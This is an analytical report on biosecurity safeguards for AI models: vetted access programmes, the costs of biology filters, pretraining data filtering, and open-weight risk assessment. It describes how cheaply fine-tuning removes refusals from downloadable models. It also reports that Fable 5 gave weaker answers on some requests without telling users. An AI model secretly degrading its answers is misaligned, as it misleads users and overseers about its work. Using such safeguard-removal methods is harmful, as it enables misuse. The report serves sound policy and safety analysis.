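OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) requires organisations seeking access to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight that prevent misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI opened access to large business customers in the United States in April and extended it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

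According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, approval for the Discovery tier does not include access to the Research models. OpenAI monitors Discovery users more strictly, even though their model is less advanced. This makes sense if OpenAI knows less about them, and it means vetting and monitoring can partly substitute for each other. Neither tier lets customers give outsiders access through their own products.

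OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for ordinary models, requires proof of identity and research that fits the institution's mission. It also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. Applicants must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse, and they agree to cover certain legal costs if someone uses their access in breach of the terms.

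OpenAI says in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that approved institutions can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but that it still blocks help with making weapons. It also concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* that OpenAI also sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for vetted outside developers who build tools for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. Google does not appear to have announced a comparable programme that loosens Gemini's biological safeguards for vetted scientists.

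### What the restrictions cost research

Safeguards seem to have little effect on most scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of research tasks done at a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is well within the test's margin of error. Physicists and astronomers may rarely notice the biology filter.

The losses fall on people in restricted fields, so an average hides them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93% to 56% and its rank from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks sent to it, for an overall rate of 22.0%. These figures imply that about 15% of the tasks went to Opus 4.8,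 the weaker model, at least three times the share that Anthropic reported for ordinary sessions.

Treating answers from two models as if they came from one complicates comparisons of AI products and makes research harder to reproduce. Suppose a biologist used Fable 5 to interpret a set of measurements in July, and a colleague repeated the analysis in late August with the same prompt. Opus 4.8 may have produced the first answer and Fable 5 the second, but both scientists would write "Claude Fable 5" in their methods, so readers could not tell that the model had changed.

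IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and every fallback, and to repeat any analysis that matters. This sensible advice works only if the company discloses fallbacks. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 did so for its biology restrictions, but that at launch it gave weaker answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling users. If a biology filter did that, scientists could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best.

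Unequal access is harder to fix with good record-keeping. American companies could apply for GPT-Rosalind nearly five months before foreign ones. OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories is open only to US universities and doesn't include the programming interface that a laboratory would need to build the model into its own software. Requirements such as naming an insider-threat lead are much harder for a two-person start-up to meet than for a large drug company. A small public health laboratory abroad may be the least likely to get approval, even when it has the best reasons to study a local virus.

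Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced a year of free or discounted Claude subscriptions for 10,000 scientists around the world. The offer helps people who couldn't afford Claude, but biologists who receive it still need separate verification to use Claude's restricted abilities.

How much an excluded scientist loses depends on the task and on which other models are available. In one test at its launch, GPT-Rosalind did better than OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on six of 11 kinds of research task, so the general model was no worse on the other five. A good answer may also be available from a model with no filter, as the researcher who tested Opus 5.5 found.

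### Can identity replace intent?

More training examples won't teach a classifier to tell an honest request from a malicious one when the two are identical. Anthropic concluded from its misuse cases that advanced technical work has this problem, so it favours vetting users instead.

The first part of this argument is sound for research-level biology. It is much less convincing for elementary questions, where the August revision suggests that text alone is often enough. People should not have to verify their identity to ask basic questions, such as those about mitochondria.

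The second part follows less directly than it seems to, because knowing who someone is doesn't show what they intend either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Such a person could probably have passed a check of name, employer and research purpose. The biologists in Anthropic's misuse cases were working scientists too. A check might have excluded them because of where they worked, but it would not have shown what they meant to do.

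Vetting helps only if people who mean harm are less likely to pass than everyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 biologists apply and ten of them are dangerous. If the company approves 80% of the honest applicants and 20% of the dangerous ones, it admits 7,992 honest scientists and two dangerous ones. But if the dangerous applicants are insiders with excellent references, they may pass at the same 80% rate, and eight would get in. The company would then have turned away 1,998 honest scientists and reduced the danger no more than by rejecting the same share of applicants at random.

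Real programmes have some advantages over this simple picture. They are very unlikely to approve a would-be attacker who has no laboratory or institution, and most novices have neither. People may also behave more carefully when their names are attached to an account and their employer has promised to report misuse. If something does go wrong, investigators have a place to start. Unlike a single check at the start, continued monitoring can also catch someone whose plans change after approval.

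Developers could reasonably let everyone ask about ordinary biology and medicine, and require identity checks only for work where a model could give a skilled person dangerous help. Anthropic has moved in that direction since June. The large area between the two, which includes much of modern drug development, remains in dispute. The restrictions there rest on a judgement that the possible harm outweighs the delay to useful research, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an estimate of that delay. They could at least report how many applicants they turn down, how long a decision takes and which countries successful applicants come from.

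## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of models that anyone can download?

Dangerous knowledge can partly be kept out of these models, but nobody has shown that it will stay out. Classifiers and identity checks work only while the developer runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifier off and train the model to stop refusing. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In language models, this has resisted tampering better than earlier methods, but in protein models, researchers undid it with less than $80 of computing. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were only about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions on closed models don't delay access to similar capabilities for long.

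### Why hosted safeguards don't carry over

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer can't review their conversations or ban them. The downloaded weights include the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but developers usually add this late, through fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning tends to change a model's behaviour more than its knowledge, and more fine-tuning can reverse the change. An organisation can even do this by accident when it adapts a model to its own documents.

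Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, gave an early warning that safeguards can be removed from downloadable models. They asked 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, to pose as attackers who were open about their intentions. The participants asked two versions of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, how to obtain a dangerous virus. The original almost always refused, but a version that other developers had modified to remove its safeguards nearly always tried to answer. The modification had cost about $200, while training the original had cost roughly $5 million.

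None of the 17 participants gathered all the information they would have needed in one to three hours, though one came close. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, no matter how good the models' safeguards were. They suggested making developers legally liable for very damaging misuse.

The exercise is good evidence that people can cheaply remove a model's refusals. It is much weaker evidence that the answers were useful, because there was no comparison group using only the internet and the models often invented facts and citations. *Public Weights?* (2023), a blog post by a SecureBio colleague of some of the researchers, praised parts of the paper but complained that it did not settle on a message. The researchers' prediction also assumes that the weights contain the dangerous knowledge, which data filtering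 tries to prevent.

### How pretraining data filtering works

The developer first has to choose what to remove from the training data. This is as difficult as writing rules for a classifier, because so much of the material is dual-use. The developer can correct a classifier's mistakes later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but correcting a filtering mistake may mean training the model again. A filtering mistake also affects everything the model learns, rather than one conversation.

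Next, software searches the training data, which can run to hundreds of millions of documents, and removes whatever matches. The developer trains the model from scratch on the rest, then tests whether it lacks the targeted knowledge and is still good at everything else, ideally by comparing it with a model that differs only in being trained on the unfiltered data. For an open-weight model, the developer also needs to test how hard it would be for somebody to train the missing material back in.

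O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did all of this with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter let through any document that contained fewer than two words from a list, which was about 92% of them. The strictest version removed all the others. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

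O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological threats. Such tests can be misleading. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this one, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and basic biology.

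That last result is slightly less reassuring than it sounds. The biology test covered high school and college questions but left out virology and medical genomics, because they overlapped too much with the material the filter had targeted. A virologist might therefore notice the filter, though a student probably would not.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is a small adjustment to the weights). The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give them the knowledge either, though it quickly broke the safeguards that the researchers had added after training for comparison.

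This is a large improvement on earlier methods but not a large obstacle, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text on which the models were first trained. A later study estimates that the computing for one such attempt would cost less than $100. Obtaining the data may be harder. The collection of texts that O'Brien and colleagues used, along with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to build, and they think good material on truly dangerous subjects would be even harder to assemble. If so, filtering would be a much bigger problem for a novice than for a state programme, which has its own experts and documents.

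Filtering also can't stop a model from using information supplied during a conversation. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a person who can already find the right passage may not gain much from a model. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives this some support, because AI made no difference on the one exercise in which everybody received the key scientific paper at the start. But this was only one task, and a beginner may still need help understanding what she has found.

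### What Anthropic found

Anthropic ran its own experiment at about the same time and got a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's pretraining data. It is one of the few published tests of a safeguard that covers physics as well as biology. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, while scores for general knowledge, science, writing and code did not fall significantly.

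Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction, because random guessing would score 25%:

1 − (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The calculation is fair, but even the unfiltered model scored less than nine points better than guessing. It had little dangerous knowledge to begin with, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that knows far more. Chen and colleagues did not test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge, but listed this as future work.

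Chen and colleagues also found that a filter's accuracy on artificial examples was a poor guide to its usefulness. Of the six kinds of filter they built, the one that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at sorting test documents written by a model. It was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a cheaper filter had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, a problem Anthropic also had when it tried its nuclear classifier on real conversations.

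Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument", because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants to serve vaccine researchers as well as the public would have to train two models. Anthropic has also shown that training can confine dual-use knowledge to a small part of a model's weights, which the developer can then remove. One training run would produce a full model for vetted scientists and a reduced one for everyone else. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler method for hosted models, in which the developer filters the model and lets only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. Neither method would let a developer publish the full model safely.

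### Protein models

Developers of specialised biological models often publish the weights, and their main safeguard has been filtering the training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. The best evidence on whether filtering works comes from an October 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities.

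In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models on protein sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists write as a string of letters. Each model learns by filling in letters that the researchers have hidden, and scientists can then use it for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained some models on all the available sequences, and others on sets that excluded either all viral sequences or only those from viruses that infect people.

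The filter was selective. On one test, the researchers compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where a score of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They looked at how much the score improved as the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters:

| Proteins tested | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with viral proteins removed | Share of the improvement kept |
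|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

So the larger the model, the more the filter held back its work on viruses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) had reported the same trend in language models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The trend is encouraging because a safeguard that weakened as models grew would soon be useless.

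But the loss varied widely between virus families. On the mutation test, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for most of it, and they were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the largest model got worse. The filter made almost no difference for some other families, but the unfiltered models were not very good at those viruses either, so they had less ability to lose.

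The filter was also easy to undo, because training the models further on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost ability. In the most expensive case, this cost between $47 and $79 in rented computing and took less than half a percent of the data used in the original training. Larger models cost more to retrain. The largest needed at least three times as much computing as the next largest, so the cost of retraining could become a serious obstacle for much bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues published the result as a warning but withheld their models, the filtered data and the retraining code.

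Filtering will probably protect a sequence model less well than a language model. Sequence models are much smaller, so retraining them is cheap. The missing data is also easy to get, since public databases hold most known protein sequences in a standard format, whereas the dangerous knowledge in a language model comes from prose that an expert would have to find and check. The $80 figure excludes the work of collecting data, which is reasonable for proteins but would be misleading for language models.

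People who want to misuse a protein model still need to know what to do with it, and some can't retrain a model. GovAI expects filtering to slow or deter misuse of biological models, but not to prevent it. It also warns that AI agents that write code could help people without the right skills remove such safeguards.

A different safeguard would be to restrict access to the sequence of any worrying new virus that scientists discover. This might keep models from becoming good at predicting its proteins, because when the researchers removed the data on some families of viruses, the models generally did not make up for it by learning from other families. It would not help with sequences that are already public.

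The study is limited to one type of model, and the researchers trained each version only once. It also measures the models' ability with viral proteins, and nobody has a reliable way to tell from that how dangerous a model is.

### How the developer of Beam assessed its risk

In November 2026, Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited". Under the company's rules, this means Beam does not materially add to the threat "relative to comparable open-weight models".

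Reflection AI filtered Beam's training data mainly to remove duplicates, personal information and sexual content. The company says it will add filters for individual dangers in future. For biology, it relied on training Beam to refuse dangerous requests. On one test, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, the second-highest rate of the 13 open-weight models compared, and answered 97% of the harmless ones. This training helps against casual misuse, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

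The more important question is what Beam knows. Reflection AI gave all 13 models four of SecureBio's tests:

| Test | Human expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th |
| World-Class Bio | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 8th |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% | Joint 3rd |
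| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% | 1st |

Beam beat the human reference on every test. It came first on the test about human pathogens, but four other models were within a point. On two further tests, in which agents designed DNA sequences on a computer, it ranked 11th by average result.

OpenAI relied partly on an earlier version of the virology test when it decided to treat GPT-6 Astra as dangerous enough to need strong safeguards. Reflection AI had a similar kind of evidence but rated Beam very differently, because it assessed whether Beam would give people more help than they could already get from other open-weight models, while OpenAI assesses whether a model could meaningfully help somebody with basic training.

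A small trial addressed this question more directly. Twenty people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use Beam, and the other ten could use Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model. An expert scored each plan, but none were tested in a laboratory.

The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but nearly all of this difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi group's average would have been about 1.1. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero, so the median in both groups was zero.

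Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant and treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't show this because it had no internet-only group and so did not measure uplift. Ten people are also too few to rule out a rare success. If none of ten people writes a good plan, the true share who could might still be as high as 26%. And if Beam refused some of the questions, its low score could partly reflect a safeguard that an attacker would remove.

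The trial gives a little evidence that Beam is no more dangerous than Kimi K3 when a complete beginner uses it, but it is much less informative about people with some training. Active Site's results suggest that a few capable people may account for most of the successes in any group of novices, and the one high score in the Kimi group fits that pattern.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

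Reflection AI's approach assesses marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what already exists. This is appealing because, if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, keeping a second one private protects nobody and deprives researchers of a model they could inspect, test and improve. Comparing each release with a world without AI would attribute existing dangers to the new model.

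The objection to judging a model by the risk it adds to existing open-weight models is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best open-weight model gives a certain kind of attacker a 2% chance of success, and that developers regard any increase of up to one-fifth as immaterial. The next model raises the chance to 2.4%, and its developer calls the added risk limited. After five such releases the chance is 2% × 1.2⁵, or about 5%, which is two and a half times the original risk even though every developer followed the rule. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem but ignores what attackers can already download.

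A rule based on marginal risk also assumes that the earlier releases were acceptable. If Kimi K3 should not have been made public, Beam being no worse suggests that withholding Beam would achieve little, but not that the overall risk is low. Readers could easily misread Reflection AI's rating as a claim of low overall risk.

The objection applies only weakly to Beam, which was behind the leading models on most of the biology tests and so probably raised the baseline very little. The objection would apply much more strongly to the first open-weight model that was clearly better at biology than all the others, because its developer could not point to an equivalent. A developer could reasonably compare a new model with both current open-weight models and those available on a fixed earlier date, so that readers could see how much the new model adds and how much capability has increased since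 that date.

### How much time restrictions on closed models buy

Open-weight models also limit what the safeguards on Claude, GPT and Gemini can achieve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using its own index of general ability, found an average gap of four months in the first part of the year.

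The gap seems to be somewhat wider in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months for models released in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. An October estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page is six to seven months. There is less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it.

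If biology follows the same pattern, restricting a new closed model keeps its abilities from the public for perhaps three to seven months. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. With a four-month gap, an open-weight model of similar general ability would have appeared in early October.

These figures compare models that the public can use, so they understate the lead of models that companies release only to vetted users or not at all. They also come from tests of ability, and a model that matches last summer's best scores may still be less reliable over a long project. Running a very large model takes expensive hardware, although people can rent it. But an unrestricted open-weight model may already be the better choice for some questions that a closed model's safeguards block, as the researcher who tested Opus 5.5 found.

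A few months can still help if companies use them to notice how people misuse a model and governments use them to prepare. But the important defences take longer to build. An open-weight equivalent of a closed model released in December 2026 could arrive between March and July 2027, before the new American rules on DNA orders take full effect in October. Active Site's laboratory trial took more than a year to set up, so a similar trial begun when a closed model came out would probably still be under way when people could download an equivalent.

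Filtering could lengthen the delay for biology without holding back open-weight models in other fields. Most of the leading open-weight developers would have to do it, because an attacker needs only one good unfiltered model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it had worked.
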